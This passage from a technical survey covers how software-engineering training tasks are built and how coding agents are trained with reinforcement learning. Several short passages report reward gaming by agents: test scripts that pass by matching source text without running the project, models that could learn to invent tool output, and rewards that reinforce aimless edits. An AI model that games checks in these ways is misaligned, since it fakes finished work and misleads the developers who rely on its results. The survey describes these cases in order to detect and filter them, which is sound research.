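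Most of the tasks lost after project selection were lost during set-up and testing. On a sample of 103 tasks with known set-ups, the best agent reproduced the correct test results in 27% of single attempts, and for 63% of tasks when allowed ten attempts. The corresponding figures for a fixed sequence of model calls were 12% and 16%. Badertdinov and colleagues allowed one attempt per project to save compute, so more retries would probably recover many tasks. The model calls for set-up cost about $1,900, but building the containers took about 26,400 machine-hours.

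Tests from a pull request can check for behavior that isn't described in the issue. In one SWE-bench task, a user of the library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires a deprecation warning whose exact wording the developers chose while discussing the pull request, and the agent cannot see that discussion. When professional developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, they flagged 38.3% for vague problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any one of three reviewers found a serious fault, so these figures are on the high side. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

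Badertdinov and colleagues label such faults instead of removing every affected task, and they supply the names and signatures of the code that the tests call. In a small check, the model Gemini solved 34% of clean tasks within three attempts but only 4% of those labeled with a suspected fault. Their collection leaves out software that needs several services or an external database, because each task has to fit in one container.

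### Tasks from commits

Most code changes have no matching issue, but projects record them as commits, which are saved sets of edits. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) built tasks directly from these commits. Where a commit had no suitable tests, the researchers generated fail-to-pass tests automatically. A language model then wrote the task statement. Its statements tended to be generic when it was given only the code change, so the researchers also supplied the failing tests and their output, which resemble the evidence in a good bug report.

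This gave Jain and colleagues 8,135 tasks, over 2.5 times as many as they could have collected from real issues. The generated issue statements also seemed to work about as well as real ones for training. A model fine-tuned on 400 successful rollouts from tasks with real issues solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and one fine-tuned on 400 from tasks with generated issues solved 27.8%.

However, a generated statement can reveal too much. Badertdinov and colleagues made more than 120,000 further tasks from pull requests without issues, and checked their method for generating statements on 509 pull requests that already had reference statements. Of the generated statements, 23% revealed some implementation detail, and 2.4% gave away the solution outright. Real reports are also vaguer and messier than generated ones, so a model trained only on generated ones gets less practice at working out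 what a user wants.

### Tasks from deliberately broken code

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the usual order by first getting a current version of each project running and then breaking it in many ways. The researchers kept each change that made at least one passing test fail, and the original code serves as the solution. Since the tasks from one project share a container, 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects took up 295 gigabytes. The researchers estimated that separate containers would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes. The dataset cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours.

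They compared four ways of making bugs by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 507 successful rollouts from each:

| Way of making the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model inserts an error | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A language model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program alters the code at random | 40.2% | almost nothing | 8.6% |
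| A language model undoes a past pull request | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |

The last three scores are within the margin of error of one another. Asking a model outright for a bug was cheap and productive but produced the least useful training data. The model's median change was three lines long.

Deliberately breaking working code can produce nearly unlimited tasks wherever good tests exist, but not in code that no test covers. The bugs may also differ from those that people make. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that agents trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than those trained on SWE-Gym, even though SWE-smith is far larger, and concludes that real tasks are inherently more effective. The comparison somewhat favours SWE-Gym, because Pan and colleagues modelled its tasks closely on SWE-bench, the benchmark used to evaluate the agents. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make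 inserted bugs more realistic by reversing real bug fixes and training a model on them, so that it learns to insert bugs like those developers have fixed.

These comparisons share two limits. The researchers fine-tuned models on successful rollouts instead of using reinforcement learning, so the results show only which tasks yield good examples to imitate. The comparisons also rely on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since stopped reporting because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. This is less of a problem when researchers compare copies of the same base model, as Jain and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did.

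### From hundreds of tasks to hundreds of thousands

In June 2025, Da and colleagues published a study of reinforcement learning on 817 environments, most of them from SWE-Gym. By February 2026, one company had nearly a thousand times as many.

| Dataset | Date | Tasks | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 2,438 | Issues and pull requests |
| R2E-Gym | April 2025 | 8,135 | Commits |
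| SWE-smith | April 2025 | 50,137 | Deliberately broken code |
| Agent-RLVR | June 2025 | 817 | Issues and pull requests |
| SWE-rebench V2 | February 2026 | 32,079 | Issues and pull requests |
| SWE-Universe | February 2026 | 807,693 | Mostly issues and pull requests |

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team built the largest of these. The team filtered 33.3 million pull requests down to about a million and assigned an agent to each. The agent installs the project and writes a script, `evaluation.sh`, that runs the developers' tests or its own. It has commands to apply and remove the developers' fix, so it can check that the script fails without the fix and passes with it. Letting the agent revise failed scripts raised its success rate on held-out pull requests from 82.6% to 94%.

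A script can meet that condition without running the project, simply by searching the source files for a line that the fix adds. A language model therefore inspects each script and rejects those that only match text. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two states in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% did so by running code. Alibaba's smaller specialised model reached 82.5% and 78.4%.

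The resulting tasks still vary in quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some task statements are ambiguous and that some tests do not match the statements, and the agent they built to judge quality agrees with human labels only 79% of the time. Even so, reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python.

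Other developers also build such tasks in bulk. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model of that name, describes more than 10,000 environments built from issues and pull requests in nine programming languages. To produce bugs faster, *SWE-Hub* (2026) gives each candidate bug its own fresh sandbox, so a cluster can test many at once without resetting a shared copy of the project.

In July 2026, Prime Intellect put more than 365,000 tasks from 23 existing datasets behind a single interface. About 198,000 are software engineering tasks and 28,600 are command-line tasks. The other 137,600 are search questions. A language model grades the answers to many of these, which puts those questions outside a strict definition of verifiable rewards.

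Prime Intellect also checked whether the tests in several of the datasets failed on the unedited code and passed with the reference fix, retrying failures up to ten times. R2E-Gym's training subset lost only 56 of its 4,578 tasks, but a multilingual dataset from ByteDance shrank from 4,703 to 2,232. The filtered version of SWE-rebench V2 has 6,275 of the original 32,079 tasks, partly because the company dropped whole languages whose containers did not work. Prime Intellect's headline total still counts all 32,079, so it overstates the supply of tasks ready for training.

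### CodeMidas: working code with a part removed

All these sources depend on an issue, commit or test that developers left behind. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, September 2026), from Xiaomi and several universities, needs only source code. Its agents remove a working feature from a project, and the model being trained must rebuild it.

In the first stage, task design, an agent looks for a feature with a public interface and results that a test can observe, such as a command's output or a function's return value. In a calendar program, it might choose the command that prints a month. The agent then deletes the core of the feature, adjusts the surrounding code so that the project still makes sense, and keeps the original as the reference solution. The task statement specifies the inputs and the required behaviour but leaves the internal design to the solver.

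Next, an agent derives tests by running the original code. It might run the calendar code for February 1900 and February 2000 and record the output. The tests require an exact match only where the statement specifies the exact result. If the statement requires a certain type of error for an invalid month, the test checks the type and ignores the wording. Another review removes any requirement that the statement does not support, which addresses the fault in the scikit-learn task. However, a bug in the original code can end up in the tests. If the calendar wrongly gave February 1900 a 29th day, the tests could require that extra day unless the review caught the error.

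The agents then prepare the container by installing the project's dependencies and deleting compiled files, cached copies and old tests that could reveal the missing code. Ye and colleagues check each task in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in two containers that hold the incomplete project and pass in four that hold the reference solution. This catches most badly unstable tests but misses many mildly unstable ones. A test suite that passes a correct solution half the time has a 6% chance of passing all four runs, while one that passes it 90% of the time has a 66% chance.

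Three filters follow, all based on agents' attempts:

- In the leak search, an agent tries to recover the solution without doing the work. It looks through caches, compiled files and installed copies of the project. A separate reviewer checks its findings, and the researchers reject the task if the leak is real.
- In the review of verdicts, a coding agent attempts the task four times. A reviewing agent judges each solution against the statement and compares its judgement with the test result. The researchers reject the task if faulty tests passed a wrong solution or failed a correct one.
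- In the last filter, a strong model makes several more attempts. The researchers keep the task only if some succeed and some fail, since uniform results give GRPO nothing to compare and may point to a defect.

The finished training set has 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution adds or deletes 142 lines, and about two-thirds of the solutions touch more than one source file. The tasks give less practice at diagnosis than bug reports do, because each task's statement already describes what is missing.

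### What training on CodeMidas achieved

Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. The model made 32 attempts at each task and received a reward of 1 or 0 for each. An attempt could run for up to 500 turns and 516,096 response tokens, nearly eight times R1-Zero's final length limit.

The trained model improved on all five external benchmarks. Its score on Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. On ProgramBench, where models write whole programs, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

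On the DeepSWE benchmark, the score rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. This benchmark, made by the company Datacurve, is unrelated to the DeepSWE coding agent that other researchers trained in 2025. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) cites that agent as an example of test-based rewards. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 113 original tasks from 91 projects, and each task has a hand-written checker. The gain therefore amounts to about 13 more tasks solved. Datacurve reports that the reference solutions average 668 lines, so most are probably much longer than those in CodeMidas.

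To find out whether the filtering mattered, the researchers trained the same model on random subsets of the finished tasks and on about 8,000 tasks that had skipped the cleaning, the six-container check and all three filters. The last column gives results on 200 CodeMidas tasks that they had held back from training:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE benchmark | Held-back CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
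| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

Training on the 3,000 filtered tasks also led to a higher score than training on the unfiltered ones on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, but the difference was less than 0.6 points. Even 1,000 filtered tasks led to slightly higher scores than 8,000 unfiltered ones on the two evaluations in the table.

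Having more unfiltered tasks may have helped little because the runs were short. The published learning curves cover 70 training steps. If each step used 32 tasks, as the listed batch size suggests, a run drew only 2,240 tasks, fewer than the 3,000-task subset contains. The experiment is therefore better evidence that filtering helps than that more tasks help, and chance may explain part of the difference in results between 3,000 and 5,545 tasks.

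The comparison also does not show which filter helped. Unfiltered tasks include more that the model always or never solves, so some of the benefit may come from difficulty better suited to the model rather than from more accurate tests. Ye and colleagues also did not train the same model on tasks built from issues, commits or inserted bugs, so it is unclear whether tasks built by removing features are better for training.

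## How an agent is trained over many tool calls

DeepSeek-R1 improved much less at repairing software than at mathematics. Da and colleagues list its score on SWE-bench Verified as 49.2%, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3 with the same harness. DeepSeek had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software because evaluating a repair took so long. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* proposed fine-tuning later models on attempts that had passed the tests, or evaluating attempts asynchronously so that training would not have to wait for the results. Developers of coding agents have since used both methods.

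### One attempt, turn by turn

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes a simple agent loop. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and exactly one command. The harness returns the command's output, and the model writes its next turn with the whole history in its context. The model can use ordinary shell commands, search tools and a tool that replaces a range of lines in a file. The `submit` command ends the attempt.

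One of their tasks comes from DeepChem, a Python library. A user had removed one row from a ten-row dataset with `set_shard()`, but `get_shape()` still reported ten rows. A successful attempt might go like this:

1. The agent reads the report and writes a short script that reproduces the wrong result.
2. It searches the project for the two functions and opens the file that defines them.
3. It works out why the old size survives, edits the code and runs its script again.
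4. The script now reports nine rows, so the agent calls `submit`.
5. The system runs a test that the agent has not seen, which also expects nine rows, and gives a reward of 1.

The developers' fix added one line. Most of the work in such a task is finding where to make the change, and the agent receives any reward only after finishing the whole task.

### Why tool output stays out of the update

A rollout mixes text that the model wrote with text that came from the sandbox. Let h_t be the history up to turn t, a_t the model's turn and o_{t+1} the output that follows. The probability of the whole rollout τ is

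P(τ) = ∏ π_θ(a_t | h_t) · P(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t).

The first factor depends on the model's parameters θ. The second depends only on how the software behaves. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of every sandbox term is zero:

∇ log P(τ) = Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t).

The update should therefore use only the tokens the model wrote. Developers do this by multiplying each token's term in the loss by a mask, which is 1 for the model's tokens and 0 for tool output. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes a coding agent called DeepSWE-Preview, presents this masking as the step that extends GRPO to many turns. If 14,000 of a rollout's 20,000 tokens are file contents and test logs, the update adjusts the probabilities of the other 6,000.

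The model still reads the masked text before choosing its next action. Without the mask, training on a passing rollout would also make the model more likely to write test logs itself, and it could learn to invent a tool's output instead of calling the tool.

### Attempts that run out of time or turns

In DeepSWE-Preview's training, an agent's patch received a reward of 0 if its tests took longer than five minutes. The official benchmark allows 30 minutes. The shorter limit speeds up training, but a correct patch in a project with slow tests can count as a failure.

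Other agents run out of turns, time or text before they submit. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues, 2025) records such attempts as failures. Together AI left them out of the training update because an agent may fix a bug by chance within ten turns, fail to notice, and go on to edit unrelated files. If the code still passes at the end, the reward reinforces the aimless editing too. In a trial with a 14-billion-parameter model, leaving these attempts out prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

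Golubev and colleagues warn against this. In their runs, over-long attempts often came from an agent repeating itself in a loop. Discarding those attempts removes the examples that would teach the model to stop looping, and the loops can become more common. They kept the attempts and subtracted a penalty for length. For an attempt of n turns, with n at least 10, the reward is

R + (10 − n) / (T − 10),

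where R is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and T is the turn limit. With a limit of 40, a success after 25 turns earns 0.5, and a success on the last turn earns 0, the same as a quick failure.

Counting every unsubmitted attempt as a failure would address both concerns, because lucky passes would earn nothing and loops would still be penalized. But it would also penalize the model for delays it did not cause. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team, reports at least one sandbox failure in about 16% of a sample of early rollouts for the previous version of the team's coding model. Nearly full disks caused timeouts that spoiled 6–7% of rollouts. Incorrect system variables corrupted the test results of another 6–7%, in effect turning passes into failures or the reverse.

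The team had first blamed its learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. Repairing the sandboxes cut the error rate to below 2% and made training collapses about ten times rarer.

### Thousands of sandboxes

Agents change files as they work, so each attempt runs in its own container with its own copy of the project. Each training step for DeepSWE-Preview used 64 tasks with eight attempts each, so 512 containers ran in parallel. Other experiments brought the total to thousands of containers at a time, enough to crash Docker, the program that managed them. The team moved to Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines, and copied the project files to local disks in advance so that containers could start quickly.

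Golubev and colleagues gave each agent half a processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory. These are small amounts for one agent, but the first stage of training collected 3,000 attempts per iteration. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a platform that keeps several thousand containers running at once and destroys each one as soon as the tests produce a result.

The largest published figure is 51 million microVMs (small virtual machines), used in agent training for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The figure comes from *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on Moonshot's technical report. If each microVM served a single attempt, there were nearly ten times as many attempts as there were graded outputs in R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek has also built a system for agent training, described in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang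 and colleagues, 2026).

### Slow attempts and older weights

In synchronous training, the model finishes a whole batch of attempts before the next update begins. Golubev and colleagues chose this method because it was simpler, but they say its main drawback is waiting for the slowest attempt. If attempts take eight minutes on average and the slowest takes 20, each slot in the batch is idle for an average of 60% of those 20 minutes. The gap was much larger in the projects that Zhu and colleagues studied, where building the software took three minutes on average but occasionally more than an hour. They trained only on cases whose first build took less than 100 seconds, which kept training fast but left out the slowest projects.

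Asynchronous training removes the wait. In the usual arrangement, one set of GPUs generates attempts continuously while another updates the model with whatever has finished. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) credits this arrangement to a system called AReaL. *MOLT* (2026), which describes a training framework, reports that asynchronous training ran 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training. Two sets of GPUs can be too expensive for a small team, so *Agent Lightning v1.0* proposes using one set for both jobs. When enough data has arrived, the system holds back new requests to the model, lets current ones finish, updates the model and then resumes, so the only effect on an agent in the middle of a task is a slower reply.

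The drawback of running generation and training at the same time is staleness, the number of updates between the weights that produced an attempt and the weights now in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes agent training in which generation never waits for a batch to finish. When new weights arrive, the system interrupts each unfinished attempt and keeps the part already written. An attempt of 100 turns could therefore start under one version of the model and finish under another.

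GRPO's probability ratio partly corrects for this, but only token by token, so it does not account for whether the newer model would have opened the same files or reached the same error. As the two versions diverge, more tokens also reach the clipping limit and stop contributing to the update. Developers therefore limit staleness in some runs. *K2-Horizon* allowed a difference of one update for some specialist models and trained others fully asynchronously.

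Synchronous training can still involve some old data. Golubev and colleagues made between two and eight updates from each collection of attempts, so the later updates used attempts from a slightly older version of the model.

The ratio can also be wrong when the weights are the same. Midway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generated attempts, and the new version discarded unlikely tokens. Suppose it removes tokens with a combined probability of 20%. A remaining token to which the model gives a probability of 0.4 is then sampled with probability 0.5, but the training formula still uses 0.4. The team's test scores rose at first, fell after five to ten iterations, and recovered when the team restored ordinary sampling.

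*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a related fault. Many harnesses store the conversation as text and convert it back into tokens for each request. The same word can be split into tokens in more than one way, so the model may be trained on tokens it never generated. In tasks of about 200 turns, this happened in roughly 40% of samples. The team solved it by passing the original tokens directly. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, check for such faults by comparing the probabilities recorded during generation with those computed in training, and report a correlation above 0.99.

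### The open experiments of 2024 and 2025

RLEF, the 2024 method that let a model revise its code after running it, was a forerunner of this kind of training. It used PPO on self-contained programming problems, so the model did not have to find its way around a large project. Three experiments in the summer of 2025 applied reinforcement learning to real repositories and tested the results on SWE-bench Verified:

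| Experiment | Starting model | Training tasks | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-RLVR, by Da and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 817 | Pass or fail, used to pair good and bad attempts | 9.4% | 22.4% |
| DeepSWE-Preview, by Together AI and Agentica | Qwen3-32B | About 4,500 | 1 if the chosen tests pass, otherwise 0 | 23% | 42.2% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7,249 | 1 or 0, minus a penalty for long attempts | 11.4% | 39.0% |

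Golubev and colleagues began with a model that often failed to use the tools because it wrote commands in the wrong format or issued several at once. They had it attempt each task ten times, kept 6,548 successful attempts and fine-tuned it on them, leaving out any turn that had caused a formatting error. This raised the score from 11.4% to 20.5%.

Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 35.7% with a limit of 40 turns, and to 39.0% in a second stage with 80 turns, more text and harder tasks. The second stage seems to have helped less on newer tasks. The score went from 36.5% to 35.0% on problems from May 2025, and from 31.2% to 31.7% on problems from June. Both changes are within the margin of error.

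The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts also rose, from 43.0% after fine-tuning to 58.4%, so training did more than make it repeat the same successes. Ten attempts are too few to show that the agent gained new abilities, because in the mathematics experiments of Yue and colleagues, base models often caught up with the trained models only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

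Da and colleagues used hints to address the shortage of successful attempts. When the model failed a task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could see the correct patch, wrote a short plan, an explanation of the error and a pointer to the right file. The model then tried again with these hints, and its success rate on the training tasks rose from 16.9% to 20.3%. They paired successful attempts with failed ones, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and tested it without hints.

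The hints are the study's main idea, but their measured benefit is small. The full method scored 22.4%, compared with 19.8% for training without hints and 20.8% for plain fine-tuning on successful attempts. The paper reports an uncertainty of about 3.5 points on both the 22.4% and 20.8% scores. Some of the training attempts also came from Claude, so the rise from 9.4% does not measure what the model learned from its own practice. The researchers ran only one round of training on attempts collected beforehand, and their harness led the model through fixed steps to locate and repair the fault, so the result provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in an agent that chooses its own steps.

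DeepSWE-Preview is a cleaner test because it was trained with reinforcement learning alone. Its score rose by about 19 points in 200 steps, which took six days on 64 GPUs. When a model was first fine-tuned on Claude's attempts, reinforcement learning brought no improvement after 100 iterations. Golubev and colleagues did find a benefit from fine-tuning first, perhaps because their starting model struggled with the command format and they fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts.

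Together AI made little progress with tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith because all attempts at a task often failed, which left GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. R2E-Gym offered a better range of difficulty. During training, the agent also learned to adjust how much it reasoned at each step, often using about 2,000 tokens to find the cause of a bug but only 100 to 200 for a simple step such as running a script.

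DeepSWE-Preview's often-quoted score of 59% comes from making 16 attempts at each task and choosing one using a trained judge and automatically written tests. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 71.0% of tasks, and the selection method achieved somewhat more than half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

These scores are now out of date. In 2026, Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with about as many parameters as DeepSWE-Preview. Before this training, it solved between 57.2% and 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified, depending on the harness. Afterwards, it solved between 66.6% and 70.4%, without choosing among many attempts. Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from models having seen the benchmark.

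Much larger open models have also appeared, including K3, which Kimi's launch post describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, reports a score of 67.3 on Datacurve's separate DeepSWE benchmark. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 21.7 after its CodeMidas training, though the harnesses may have differed.

### What the laboratories report

Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in which the model interacted with real and synthetic environments. A year later, several laboratories were training separate specialists and then combining them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then GRPO with prompts and rewards from its own field. DeepSeek had previously followed specialist training with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, but for V4 it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation.

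In on-policy distillation, the final model writes an attempt, and a specialist model supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's, so a verifiable reward used to train the specialist can indirectly shape the final model. KAT-Coder-V2.5 learned from five specialists, covering software engineering, general tool use, terminal work, web coding and general knowledge. Its developers wanted to avoid the familiar problem of improving a model in one field and making it worse in another. The method also gives the final model guidance at every token, whereas the specialists learned from much rarer rewards.

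DeepSeek used GRPO for its specialists and Xiaomi used it for CodeMidas, but the KwaiKAT team chose PPO. The team's harnesses often divide one attempt into several training samples, for instance when they summarise earlier text or hand part of the work to a second agent. These samples share a final result but begin from different histories, so comparing them as a group, as GRPO does, makes less sense. PPO's value model can estimate the expected reward from each history separately.

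KwaiKAT also uses hints but removes them before training. On tasks the model had never solved, hints about what to inspect raised the pass rate to about 20%. The team then kept the correct patch and generated a new attempt that didn't mention the hints. This addresses a weakness measured earlier by Da and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on attempts with hints gave a score of 16.8%, compared with 20.8% for attempts without them.

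DeepSeek and KwaiKAT describe their methods in some detail, but a final benchmark score cannot show how much the agent training contributed. DeepSeek, for example, also added agent data to an earlier phase of V4's training. Xiaomi compared the same model before and after CodeMidas, which is more informative.

### Changing the harness

An agent learns in a particular harness, with its own tool names, limits and ways of showing results. Zhu and colleagues at LinkedIn found that the gains from training may not carry over to other harnesses. They collected about 1,000 of the company's real build failures. Their full system, which resembled the one in use, could retry a repair several times and used a language model to check the changes. It was too slow for reinforcement learning, so they trained the agent in a simplified version that gave it one error, a suggested fix and up to 30 turns.

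In the simplified version, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 7% to 27% on the validation problems and from 17% to 24% on the test problems. In the full system, the same model was only marginally better than the untrained one. A model fine-tuned on successful attempts from the full system scored 12.3% in that system, close to GPT-4.1's 15.1%, but showed no improvement in the simplified version.

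One reason may be that the agent learned a routine suited to the simplified tasks. Four-fifths of the errors involved outdated or missing software packages, and after training, 71% of the agent's tool calls ran the build and 14% upgraded a package. The researchers blame the mismatch between the two systems for the routine's failure to carry over, but the test set was small and the systems differed in several ways at once.

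According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, a model trained in a single harness can come to depend on that harness's tool-call format, its arrangement of the conversation history, or its signals for when to reflect and stop. KwaiKAT therefore trained its model in several harnesses, from the very simple mini-swe-agent to Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. It also randomly changed tool names and output formats, and added faults such as missing packages and cut-off output.

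Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested whether training in several harnesses helps. They collected 5,543 attempts at 183 SWE-Gym tasks in four harnesses and used them to further train a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. They also compared computing GRPO's advantages separately for each harness with computing them across all harnesses together. Suppose all four attempts at a task pass in harness A and all four fail in harness B. Every advantage is zero if each harness is its own group, but if the attempts are pooled, the passes get +1 and the failures get −1. Pooling gives the model more to learn from, though some of what it learns may be only that harness A is easier to use.

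Across the four training harnesses, the average score rose only slightly, by 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooling, and the larger gain could still be due to chance. In a fifth harness not used in training, the score changed by −0.03 points with separate groups and +0.13 with pooling. The choice of harness made a much larger difference, with average scores ranging from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands.

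This is weak evidence against training in many harnesses. The model was small and solved few tasks in any of them, and it learned almost entirely from a fixed set of old attempts. Du and colleagues got much larger gains with a stronger model:

| Harness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% |

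The gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8. But all three were used in training, so these scores do not show how the model would do in a new one. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is designed to test that more directly. It uses 18 harness configurations for training and holds back Claude Code for evaluation.

Developers who control both the model and the harness may not need the model to transfer to other harnesses. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* attributes part of the progress of tools like Claude Code and Codex to models that their makers train for those harnesses. According to Le, Cheng and colleagues, Moonshot varied the harness when it trained Kimi K3. Customers can run that model in any harness because its weights are open.

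*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) adapts the harness as well as the model during training. While the coding model learns, a second model looks for recurring problems in its attempts and proposes changes to the tools and feedback. A third model writes guidance for particular tasks. The researchers compared three styles of guidance by measuring how well the agent repaired code after they removed it. Explanations of the underlying mechanism worked best.

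## Partial credit and other signals beyond a final pass or fail

A coding agent may take a hundred actions before it submits its work, and the tests then return a single 1 or 0 for all of them. Working out which actions caused the success or failure is called the credit assignment problem. Researchers have tried to ease it by rewarding progress along the way or by changing where attempts begin. Some also add scores from a model that reads the code without running it.

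### Good steps in failed attempts

Here are two invented attempts at the leap-year bug in the calendar program:

| Step | Attempt A, which fails | Attempt B, which passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests and sees the one for 1900 fail | Reads the installation guide |
| 2 | Opens the file with the leap-year rule | Reads the installation guide again |
| 3 | Corrects the rule | Opens the file with the leap-year rule |
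| 4 | Tidies a nearby function and breaks the month display | Corrects the rule |
| 5 | Submits | Submits |

If two of eight attempts pass, GRPO gives every token in attempt A, which failed, an advantage of −0.58 and every token in attempt B, which passed, an advantage of +1.73. The update discourages the correction in attempt A and encourages reading the guide twice, as in attempt B. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which trains agents to write code and operate a computer's interface, uses the same rule.

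Such errors cancel out over enough attempts, because attempts that correct the rule pass more often than those that do not. But a model usually makes only 8 or 16 attempts at a task before an update, and each attempt may contain dozens of actions, so chance strongly affects what the model learns from any one group of attempts.

Wasted steps can also accumulate during training. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.6% to 58.2%, but its average attempt grew from 80 turns to 114. Their own method reached a higher score with an average of 82 turns, so most of the extra turns under GRPO were probably unnecessary.

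*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, even when the agent debugged the program much better in some than in others.

### Credit for each test passed

The simplest partial reward is the share of tests that a program passes. A model can earn most of this reward by passing the easy tests. For example, the leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4 would earn 0.75 despite missing the hardest part of the problem.

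Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, therefore give harder tests more weight. If a share ρ of the programs in a group pass a test, its initial weight is

w = e^(−2ρ).

Suppose the tests for 2024 and 2023 always pass, the one for 2000 passes 90% of the time and the one for 1900 passes 20% of the time. The faulty function then earns 39% of the total weight instead of 75%. VeRPO also reduces the weight of tests with similar pass rates, so many easy tests cannot outweigh one hard one. This lowers the faulty function's share to about 19%. VeRPO computes one advantage from these scores and adds it to a second computed from the final pass or fail.

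The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 7,400 programming problems, with up to four rounds of revision per attempt. Across six benchmarks, VeRPO scored 3.13 points higher on average than GRPO with a binary reward. The share of groups without a learning signal fell from 60–70% to below 25%.

The largest gain was on Codeforces problems, where the score rose from 31.6% to 40.4%. Only part of this gain came from partial credit, since a version of VeRPO without the test-by-test scores reached 34.7%. This is probably because VeRPO also normalises advantages differently and gives less reward for slower solutions.

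The choice of weights matters. On two of five benchmarks, a model rewarded only for the raw share of tests passed did worse than one trained with a binary reward. Adding the final verdict to the reward made the model better than the binary-reward one on all five, though still worse than one trained with the full method.

Wang and colleagues tested only self-contained programming problems. Repository repairs offer less basis for partial credit, because most SWE-bench tasks have only one test of the reported problem. An agent that finds the right file and partly fixes the bug would still fail that test.

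### Errors during the attempt

An agent also gets feedback whenever a command fails. *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses syntax errors and runtime exceptions to adjust the advantage of individual steps. The final result still contributes to the advantage, so the agent has to finish the task as well as avoid errors.

This method, GVPO, was used to train a 32-billion-parameter agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. On the harder test set, the agent scored 12.7% higher than one based on OpenAI's o1 and 3.7% higher than the best previous agent of its size trained with reinforcement learning. These comparisons are between finished agents, so they do not isolate the effect of the step-level corrections.

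An exception doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. An agent repairing SymPy's `kernS` function should run the user's example and see it crash, because the crash confirms the bug. A blanket penalty for exceptions would discourage this step, and it would miss code that runs without errors but achieves nothing.

Cui and colleagues tested a related method, G-RA, which rewards well-formed tool calls and preferred choices of tool once the final reward is high enough. G-RA scored 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified and GRPO scored 58.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, they scored 34.1% and 33.9%. The extra rewards made little difference to how many bugs the agent fixed.

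### Milestones in a repair

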